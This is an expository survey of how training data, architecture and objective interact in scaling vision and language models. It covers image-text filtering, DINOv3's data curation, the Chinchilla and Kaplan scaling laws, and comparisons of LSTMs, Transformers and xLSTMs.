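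The filter also contained outside knowledge, since OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million other pairs. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) examines whether filters work because of that knowledge or because they make better use of the same data. It proposes letting a model alternate between training and choosing its own training pairs, but notes that using only the chosen pairs exploits what the model has already learned and loses some diversity.

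How strict a filter should be depends on the size of the pool. In DataComp's smallest contest, with a pool of 12.8 million pairs, the two-step filter kept only 1.4 million and did worse than the caption filter alone.

Better datasets seem to help different designs alike. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares two designs, CLIP and MaMMUT, on three datasets of 1.4 billion image-text pairs each. MaMMUT also learns to write captions. Both designs scaled best on the same dataset. CLIP did better with less compute, but MaMMUT overtook it on all three datasets as compute grew, at around 10²⁰ operations on the best dataset.

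### One hundred billion pairs

DataComp's raw pool may have been too small to show the benefit of volume alone. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google tested a pool about eight times larger in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs in many languages and removed harmful images and personal information, but did not filter for quality. They trained networks on the full set and on random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every network processed 100 billion pairs in total, which meant 100 passes through the smallest set and one through the largest. Unlike the JFT-300M experiments, this design separates the effect of more distinct images from the effect of longer training.

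| Error of the largest network (%) | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO photograph | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Bird species, from 10 examples each | 41.6 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| Landmarks around the world | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Where a household photograph was taken, from 10 examples per place | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

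Going from 1 to 10 billion images helped on all of these tests. Going to 100 billion made no significant difference on the established benchmarks as a group (p = 0.9), but it did on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002), such as those in the last two rows. Wang and colleagues describe the established benchmarks as Western-centric. That doesn't explain every result, since the bird test is one of those benchmarks and still improved by 2.8 points. Perhaps the extra images helped most with things that are rare on the web, whatever their culture.

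Languages followed the same pattern. Seven poorly covered languages, including Telugu and Maori, made up only 0.8% of the pairs, and they gained more from the extra data than widely used languages did. This difference grew with the size of the network, which suggests that the benefit of extra data for rare material depends on network size. Raising each of the seven languages to 1% of the training mix also improved their results considerably, but made results for the other languages slightly worse.

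A bigger network can't make up for missing data. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) measures how closely a system's answers in other languages agree with its answers in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap in agreement between well-covered and poorly covered languages was 0.114 with a smaller CLIP model and 0.143 with a larger one. For Basque and Luxembourgish, agreement was lower with the larger model than with the smaller one.

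Some problems did not improve with more data. When the only options were "male" and "female", the networks labeled about 85% of random ImageNet photographs "male", whether they had trained on 1 billion pairs or 100 billion.

Wang and colleagues also tried the kind of filtering that had worked well in *DataComp*, using CLIP to choose 5 billion English pairs. They compared these with a random English sample of the same size. Models trained on the filtered set did better on established benchmarks such as ImageNet but worse on other tests, especially those of cultural diversity.

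### Learning from images alone

The DINO family of methods uses no text or labels. It trains two versions of one network, a student and a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. In DINOv3, the program cuts two large pieces and eight small ones from each photograph. The teacher processes only the large pieces, and the student processes all of them. Each outputs probabilities over a long list of "prototypes", which work like categories that nobody has named. The loss is

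−Σ_k t_k × log(s_k),

where t_k and s_k are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to prototype k. To lower it, the student has to give the same answer for a dog's ear as the teacher gives for most of the dog.

A second part of the loss measures how well the student matches the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image. The method prevents this by balancing the teacher's outputs so that each batch uses many prototypes.

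Networks trained this way used to be worse than CLIP at answering questions about images, which many researchers attributed to the lack of language. But CLIP had also trained on far more images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* removes that difference by training both methods on the same 2 billion web images, with captions for CLIP and without them for DINO. It then connects each frozen network to the same language model and tests it on 16 sets of questions. CLIP's average score largely stopped rising beyond 3 billion weights, while DINO's kept rising up to 7 billion and was higher than CLIP's from 5 billion on.

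The same paper also varied which images DINO trained on. Each of the four networks below had 2 billion weights and processed 2 billion images, counting repeats, so the one trained on the smallest set went through it nearly 80 times.

| Method and training images | Different images | Score on text and charts (%) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 2 billion | 36.1 | 53.0 |
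| DINO, all images | 2 billion | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| DINO, only images containing text | 1 billion | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| DINO, only charts, tables and documents | 26 million | 40.4 | 53.7 |

DINO, trained without captions on 1.3% of the images, beat CLIP at reading text and charts. Selecting those images lowered its score on general questions by 2.1 points. The training also relied indirectly on language, because a model trained on both images and text had picked out the charts and documents.

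### How DINOv3 chose its images

*DINOv3* starts from about 17 billion public Instagram images. Its predecessor, DINOv2, used 142 million images chosen from 1.2 billion, mostly by retrieval. Retrieval turns images into vectors and finds web images close to those in trusted datasets such as ImageNet, as *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) explains. DINOv3 combines retrieval with clustering. The developers sorted the 17 billion images into clusters at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, and sampled 1.69 billion images evenly across them so that very common subjects would not dominate. They then added the retrieved images and some standard datasets, including ImageNet without its labels.

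They tested the choice by training the same kind of network on each dataset for a fifth of the full schedule:

| Score with frozen features (%) | ImageNet | ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | Plant and animal species | Finding Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
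| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selection improved ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points but landmark search by 22.6, so testing on ImageNet alone would have missed most of the benefit. At the main run's batch size of 4,096, each of these networks processed about 0.8 billion images, less than a twentieth of the raw pool. The pool's greater size therefore could not help, and the test compares only the datasets' contents.

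### Why long training damaged local features

The largest DINOv3 network has 6.7 billion weights, and its developers hoped to train it almost indefinitely. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose throughout training, but its segmentation score, which depends on the features of individual image patches, began to fall after about 200,000 steps and eventually dropped below its early level.

The cause was a change in which patches resembled each other. Early in training, a patch showing part of an object resembled other patches of that object, but later it also resembled many irrelevant ones. The patch features had meanwhile become more like the single vector that summarises the whole image, as the whole-image part of the loss came to dominate the patch part.

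The developers' remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the current network with an earlier version of itself. Let X_S be a table with one row of features per patch from the current network, each row scaled to length 1, and let X_G be the same table from the earlier network. Multiplying each table by its own transpose gives every pairwise similarity between patches, known as a Gram matrix. The new loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices:

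L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖².

Suppose an image has two patches of dog and one of grass. If the similarity between dog and grass was 0.1 in the earlier network and is now 0.6, each of the two dog-grass pairs contributes 0.5² = 0.25. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The features can keep changing without adding to the loss as long as the similarities stay the same, as they do when all the vectors rotate together.

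The developers added this loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within another 10,000 steps. The score on the ADE20K benchmark rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier network processed larger versions of the images. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the benefits depend on the size of the network and on which earlier network is used as the reference. In its tests, a mid-sized transformer became much better at matching the same point across different views, but a larger one did not do so consistently.

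Both the data and the objective affected the result. With a linear layer on frozen features, DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20K and DINOv2 scored 49.5. The 7-billion-weight DINO from *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* was about as large as DINOv3 and was trained on 2 billion web images. It scored only 42.7, even though it had roughly six times as many weights as DINOv2 and 14 times as many training images. One reason may be that DINOv2's images more closely resembled the standard benchmarks. DINOv2 also had extra training on high-resolution images, so the comparison isn't strict.

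### The objective as a further ingredient

Changing the training objective can change which tasks a network's features suit, even when its ImageNet accuracy stays about the same. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture, images and settings. The two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP's features captured more about categories and written text, while DINO's captured more about colour and style. When tested on questions about images, CLIP did better on those that required reading text, and DINO did slightly better on those that required looking closely at the image.

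A better objective may also matter less as the dataset grows. *ITO* (2026) modifies CLIP's training and improves the average score on 26 zero-shot tests with all five training datasets. The gain was 5.6 points with about 3 million image-text pairs, around 4 with 12 to 15 million, 2.6 with 100 million, and 2.4 with DataComp's filtered set of more than a billion. The interaction is therefore negative when measured in percentage points. But the datasets also differ in how carefully people filtered them, so size may not be the only cause.

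Recent systems still rely on different sources of improvement. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) uses 161 million images, a tenth as many as DINOv3, chosen from 2 billion by a deliberately simpler procedure. It attributes its gains to the training objective. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) changes only the pretraining data, keeping the architecture, recipe and compute fixed, and reports large gains. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) changes almost everything at once. It selects 26 billion images and videos from over 100 billion, then trains on them first by reconstructing hidden patches, next by predicting hashtags and finally by matching captions. Its record results show that the combination works, but not how much each part adds.

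Extra images therefore improve a network's features only when they show things that the task requires and that the network has not yet seen often enough, provided that training is long enough to use them. About 10 billion raw image-text pairs were enough for ImageNet's categories, but increasing the number to 100 billion still improved results for Telugu captions and household objects from around the world. Careful selection can greatly reduce the number of images needed, but only if the features' intended use has been decided. Even then, the training objective affects which information from the images the features retain. During DINOv3's development, for example, longer training on well-chosen images made segmentation worse.

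## Language: from recurrent networks to Transformers

Text has a big advantage over photographs as training data because nobody has to label it. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the text already contains that word. Language researchers could therefore use enormous training sets before ImageNet existed, and some concluded that more data helped more than better methods.

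### More text instead of better methods

In 2001, most researchers compared language methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were available online. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained several simple learning methods on up to a billion words. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Nobody had to label examples by hand, because any carefully edited text shows the right choice. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, later described these results as an apparent power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in text removed about the same share of the remaining errors.

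In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) used far more text, up to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their models stored counts for up to 300 billion short phrases. To estimate how likely "mat" is after "sat on the", such a model divides the count of "sat on the mat" by the count of "sat on the". A phrase that never occurred in the training text would get a probability of zero, so these models need a rule for unseen phrases. Brants and colleagues proposed a crude one called Stupid Backoff, which drops the first word of the phrase and uses the estimate for the shorter phrase, reduced by a fixed penalty. As the training text grew, the results approached those of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a much more sophisticated rule.

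Data and method were substitutes here. The better method's lead shrank as the dataset grew, which is a negative interaction.

Two years later, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira turned this experience into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the essay whose title Sun and colleagues borrowed for their study of 300 million photographs. They observe that an incomplete, informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, and doubt that language will ever have a theory as compact as those of physics. They advise researchers to stop acting as if their goal were "extremely elegant theories" and to make use of data, their "best ally". This was good advice for choosing between hand-written rules and learning from examples, but it didn't settle which learning method would make the best use of the examples, and counting phrases turned out to be a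 poor method.

### Reading in order and reading all at once

Models that rely on phrase counts can't use a word more than a few places back. In "The keys on the table", the next word should be "are" rather than "is" because "keys", three words before the end, is plural. Recurrent networks handle this by keeping a memory of earlier words as they read.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading recurrent network before 2017. It reads one word at a time and updates two lists of numbers, a memory c and an output h:

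c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

Here g_t is the candidate content to store at word t. The other three quantities are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its own previous output. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives.

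Suppose one number in the memory records whether the subject is plural. The input gate opens at "keys" and the number becomes 1. If the forget gate is 0.9 and the input gate stays shut for the next three words, the number is 0.9³ = 0.73 when the network predicts "is" or "are". After 30 more words it would be 0.03. Training can push the forget gate closer to 1, but the memory has a fixed size, and the network has to fill it before reading the later words that determine which information is useful.

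The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps a vector for every earlier word instead of compressing them all into one memory. It combines them by attention, as the vision transformer does with patches. For word i,

output_i = Σ_j w_ij × v_j, with w_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d),

where the queries q, keys k and values v now come from words instead of patches. In a language model, j runs only over word i and the words before it, since otherwise the network could look up the answer. The table applies this to the last word of "The keys on the table", with invented scores and with values that again record number (1 for plural, −1 for singular).

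| Word | q · k / √d | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| keys | 3 | 0.78 | 1 |
| on | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| table | 1 | 0.11 | −1 |

The output is 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67, which favours "are". Distance doesn't affect this calculation. Thirty more words with a score of 0 would reduce the output to 0.31, wherever they appeared.

Transformers also suit GPUs better than LSTMs do during training. An LSTM can't process word 50 until it has the output for word 49, whereas a Transformer has the whole text available and computes every position at the same time. But attention compares all pairs of words, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, while the number of steps in an LSTM only doubles.

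### A formula for model size and text

Researchers can measure the contributions of model size and data fairly easily in language models, because they can vary both over several orders of magnitude and measure the result on a smooth scale. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

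Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in one formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of a perfect model of the text, which is above zero because even a perfect model can't always predict the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849.

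Putting numbers in shows how each term limits the other. With 300 billion tokens, B/D^b is 0.221, and with 3 trillion it is 0.114.

| Parameters | A/N^a | Loss with 300 billion tokens | Loss with 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.360 | 2.274 | 2.168 |
| 10 billion | 0.165 | 2.079 | 1.973 |
| 100 billion | 0.075 | 1.990 | 1.883 |
| 1 trillion | 0.035 | 1.949 | 1.842 |

With 300 billion training tokens, the first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.195 and the third by only 0.041. Even an infinitely large model would still have a loss of 1.914. For a model with 100 billion parameters, using ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.106, about two and a half times the reduction from using ten times as many parameters.

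The exact constants deserve some caution. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The first fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early. Its error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper reported the exponents to only two decimals, which alone was enough to bias the predictions. With the new constants, ten times the text lowers the loss of the 100-billion-parameter model by 0.075, and ten times the parameters lowers it by 0.040. More text still helps more than more parameters, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

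### Splitting a fixed amount of compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. The best split is where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally, since both require the same extra computation.

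In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported power laws they had measured at OpenAI over many orders of magnitude. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the paper recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer for every tenfold increase in compute. Most of the large models that followed trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. One of them, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. Under the re-estimated formula, 1% more parameters would have lowered Gopher's loss by 0.00018, and 1% more text would have lowered it by 0.00048.

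Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher. Its split between parameters and tokens was nearly optimal, since 1% more of either would have lowered the loss by about the same amount, 0.00028.

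The disagreement came partly from how the models were trained. Researchers normally shrink the step size gradually during training, and a model does best if the shrinking ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for runs of every length. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made short runs look worse than necessary and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Kaplan and colleagues had also used much smaller models.

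Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio only minimises loss for a given training budget. Developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

The phrase-counting models of 2007 trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla, and stored counts for 300 billion phrases, more than Chinchilla's number of parameters. The comparison is loose, since the two systems divide text into tokens differently and a count is not the same as a weight. Still, researchers had a huge amount of text and a huge model 15 years before Chinchilla. They lacked an architecture that could learn more from text than phrase counts, and the roughly 6 × 10²³ operations to train it.

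### Do larger models gain more from extra text?

In vision, larger networks gained more from extra images. The Chinchilla formula has no such interaction because it adds separate terms for model size and data, so ten times the text lowers the loss by 0.106 in every row of the table. As a share of the avoidable loss (the loss above E), however, the reduction is 18% for the smallest model and 42% for the largest.

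The formula that Kaplan and colleagues used does have an interaction, even in plain loss:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Kaplan and colleagues estimated α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. Because of the small power outside the brackets, the effect of more data depends on the size of the model. Going from 2 to 20 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.03 for a model with 10 million parameters and by about 0.27 for one with a billion. D also has a slightly different meaning in this formula. Kaplan and colleagues trained repeatedly on a limited dataset until the model stopped improving on new text, so their formula describes overfitting, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' models saw mostly fresh text.

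Later fits favour some interaction between model size and the amount of text. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) raised the sum of the two Chinchilla terms to a power fitted to the data. This clearly improved the fit, and for one of the paper's two architectures the power was around 0.25. Any value below 1 means that larger models gain more from extra text. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's kind of coupling. On one collection of training runs, its error was 0.41 inside the range used for fitting and 0.47 when predicting to new model sizes, compared with 0.77 and 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula. So text seems to resemble photographs in this respect, and the plain Chinchilla formula is a convenient simplification.

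### Where an architecture enters the formula

None of the constants in the Chinchilla formula is labelled "architecture", but a new design can change most of them. E should stay the same, because it depends on the text. The other four can move:

- A lower A makes every parameter more useful by a fixed factor. Cutting A by 20% has the same effect as nearly doubling the number of parameters, at any size.
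- A higher a makes the design's advantage grow with model size.
- A lower B makes every token more useful by a fixed factor.
- A higher b makes the advantage grow with the amount of text.

This makes the report's question precise for language. A new architecture that changes only A or a lowers the loss by the same amount on small and large datasets. One that lowers B helps most when text is scarce, much as a good inductive bias does. The newer architecture would gain proportionally more from each increase in data only if it had a higher b.

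In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for such changes. They used roughly 50 years of GPU time to train networks on larger and larger subsets of the data in four fields. For each subset they looked for the best model size, then they fitted a power law, error = constant × m^β, where m is the number of training examples.

| Task | Networks or methods compared | Exponent β |
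|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTMs with two and four layers; recurrent highway networks | −0.066 for all |
| Predicting characters | One network with two optimizers | −0.094 and −0.095 |
| Speech recognition | A convolutional and recurrent network; a network with attention | −0.299 for both |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | ResNets | −0.309 |

The exponents differ greatly between tasks. Ten times the data halves the top-1 error on ImageNet but removes only 14% of the loss in predicting words. Within a task, the exponents hardly differ. The four-layer LSTM stayed about 1.5% worse than the two-layer one as the data grew, and the highway networks, whose recurrent connections work quite differently, had nearly the same curve. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent".

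If this held everywhere, better architectures and more data would contribute separately, at least in proportional terms. A design that did better on a small dataset would keep its lead on a large one, which is why Hestness and colleagues suggested testing new designs on small datasets. But their experiments didn't include a Transformer. Their language comparisons were all between recurrent networks, and even their speech network with attention consisted largely of LSTM layers.

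Theory also gives a reason to expect stable exponents. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text alone: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The prediction matched results from two kinds of Transformer trained on two collections of text. But because the predicted exponent depends on the benefit of longer context, the theory presumably applies only to networks that can use longer context, and LSTMs may not be able to.

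### LSTMs against Transformers

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more context to draw on.

The balance between depth and width in a Transformer, by contrast, made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. Depth had made a large difference to convolutional networks between 2012 and 2015, but Transformers already have the residual connections that made very deep networks easier to train.

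*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of how the LSTM's disadvantage changes with scale. The researchers wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured efficiency by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a newer method cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss.

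They trained three families of models on C4, a large collection of web text: an LSTM with one layer, a Transformer with current components, and a "retro" Transformer with components from around 2017. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, and each family had its own search for the best step sizes. Gundlach and colleagues then subtracted 1.9 from each loss as an estimate of E, and fitted

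loss above E = K/C^η,

where C is the training compute.

| Family | K | η |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter, so the Transformer's advantage is larger nearer E. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer at 3.4 above E, and 29 times as much at 2.5 above E.

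The exponents determine how fast the gap widens. An LSTM with compute C has the same loss as a Transformer with compute C′ when 39.7/C^0.067 = 86.2/C′^0.093. The ratio C/C′ therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. The lines imply an advantage of about 77 times when extended to the compute that developers used in 2017. At 2023 levels, the retro Transformer alone would have an advantage of hundreds of times.

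The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, whereas the better method's lead over Stupid Backoff shrank. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol, in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

The refinements that came after 2017 behave more as Hestness and colleagues would have predicted. Gundlach and colleagues measured them one at a time on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

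| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The optimizer AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the non-linear function | 1.17 |
| A simpler method of rescaling | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the step size | under 1.05 |

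Together, these changes help even less than the table suggests. Multiplying the separate gains between the retro and the modern Transformer predicts a factor of 3.55, but the difference estimated from the fitted lines is 1.33. Individual training runs give 2.7, so neither estimate is precise. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9. The predictions are too high because removing one component from a design tuned around it exaggerates how much that component contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the Model T did.

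They conclude that the gains that don't depend on scale add up to less than tenfold. However, the two Transformers' exponents differ slightly, at 0.093 and 0.089. If that difference is real, the newer components would become nearly twice as valuable after a millionfold increase in compute, which is still tiny compared with the LSTM's growing disadvantage.

### How far to trust the widening gap

These were very small models. The 29-fold advantage applies at a total loss of 4.4, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 1.2%. Even at that loss, the estimate probably involves some extrapolation, because the fitted line puts an LSTM there at nearly 8 × 10¹⁷ training operations. The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

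The 2023 figures extrapolate the lines by another four to five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training had become 3,360 times more efficient by then, including a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's method. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 respectively. In an ICML conference abstract, they give the total as 6,930, about twice the figure in the current paper. The 2023 estimates are therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because it appears in the measured range.

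The estimate also includes a factor of 3.7 for the switch from Kaplan's split between parameters and text to Chinchilla's. This gain comes from using more data relative to model size, with no change of architecture, and it grows with compute once models are large. But the calculation uses the rounded constants from 2022, which Besiroglu and colleagues showed fit badly, and nobody knows how many developers followed either rule.

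The result also depends on the choice of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because it beat two at every size they tried, but that may not hold for LSTMs a thousand times larger. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better recipe might remove part of the difference, as it did for vision transformers in 2020. Sending the error signal back only 32 tokens in passages of 128 tokens also seems to have handicapped the LSTM. The short passages probably helped it, though, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly when there is a lot of context.

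The experiment's main limitation, for the question of architecture and data, is that it increases model size and training text together. At 40 tokens per parameter, a hundredfold increase in compute makes each ten times larger. The LSTM might have a lower a and make poor use of extra parameters, or a lower b and make poor use of extra text. Either would flatten its curve. The experiment is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't show that the advantage grows with data. That would take a comparison that varies the amount of text but keeps model size fixed.

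The result is also compatible with that of Hestness and colleagues, who varied the amount of data and compared recurrent networks only with each other. Gundlach and colleagues instead varied compute and compared a recurrent network with a Transformer. It may be that most changes of architecture don't affect the exponent and that the change from LSTMs to Transformers is a rare exception.

### Recurrent networks, redesigned

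The exception may be due more to the old LSTM's design than to recurrence itself. Beck and colleagues compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned recurrent network. Like a Transformer, the xLSTM computes queries, keys and values, but it stores the results in a memory of fixed size. Its memory update is linear, so during training it can process stretches of text in parallel instead of word by word.

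Beck and colleagues' comparison is far larger than Gundlach and colleagues', with 672 training runs of models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, the xLSTM had a lower loss than a Transformer trained with the same compute. At about 22 tokens per parameter, the loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer, and the exponents stayed close at much higher ratios. Beck and colleagues didn't subtract E, so these exponents aren't comparable with Gundlach and colleagues'. A well-designed recurrent network can therefore improve with scale at nearly the same rate as a Transformer, though the Transformer's slightly higher exponent could in principle let it catch up at some larger scale.

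Beck and colleagues developed the xLSTM themselves, and they trained both architectures with a recipe derived from the xLSTM's. Their Transformer uses standard attention and follows the 2023 design of Llama 2, and they measured only the loss, not performance on tasks. The xLSTM's lead could well be smaller against a Transformer that someone else had tuned. But their estimate of the best Transformer size for a given amount of compute closely matches an independent study's, which suggests that they didn't train the Transformers badly.

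Beck and colleagues attribute the xLSTM's lead to its lower compute per token rather than to better use of text or parameters. The best models of both architectures had nearly the same loss at a given number of parameters, and they did best with similar numbers of training tokens. But attention's comparisons between pairs of tokens take up a growing share of the compute as passages get longer, while the xLSTM's compute per token stays nearly constant. The same amount of compute can therefore train a larger xLSTM, and its lead grew when the researchers lengthened the passages from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. In the Chinchilla formula, the new architecture left A, B and the exponents roughly unchanged but allowed a larger N for the same compute.

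## Language: old and new models crossed with old and new text

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text. Outside such experiments, the text changed along with the models. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers were using other models to select pages from scrapes of the whole web. A recent language model therefore differs from GPT-2 in both its design and its training text. Separating the effects of the two requires training old models on new text and new models on old text.

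### Algorithmic progress or better text

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder, which they call algorithmic progress. In 2025, one researcher who had trained language models argued that much of this remainder is really progress in data. The main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which is far more capable than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 even though the two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up. On this view, Qwen3 is better because its developers trained it on huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it written by other models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and may be better on obscure material such as forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

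The example is weak evidence because Qwen3's training set was also much larger. The researcher offered no measurements but proposed a test that would use an older and a newer recipe to train models on both older and newer text, with the same compute for each.

Some people replied in defense of the algorithms. One listed methods that recent open models had adopted, including the optimizer Muon, and credited Muon with roughly halving the compute needed. That estimate may be too high. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites Wen and colleagues, who re-tested new optimizers whose inventors had claimed compute savings of 29% to 50%. Against a carefully tuned baseline, optimizers of Muon's type saved at most 9%.

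Other readers inferred from Gundlach and colleagues' results that better data seems to have contributed at most a factor of about three, if changes to models and training explain a factor of 6,930 in a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, replied that they do not claim data must account for the rest, or that their work explains improvements in capability more broadly. They measured efficiency by loss, and text that teaches a model to solve equations may hardly lower its loss on ordinary web pages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also allows that most of the progress attributed to algorithms may be due to data quality.

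### Changing only the text

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, adapted the DataComp contest to language. They fixed the model and the training recipe and let entrants choose the text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages. In one comparison, they applied several filters to the same cleaned web text and trained a model with about a billion parameters on each result. Each model's score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

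| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep the pages that other pages link to most (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Ask a language model whether each page is useful | 28.6 |
| Keep the pages that another model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Keep the pages that resemble good answers to questions | 30.2 |

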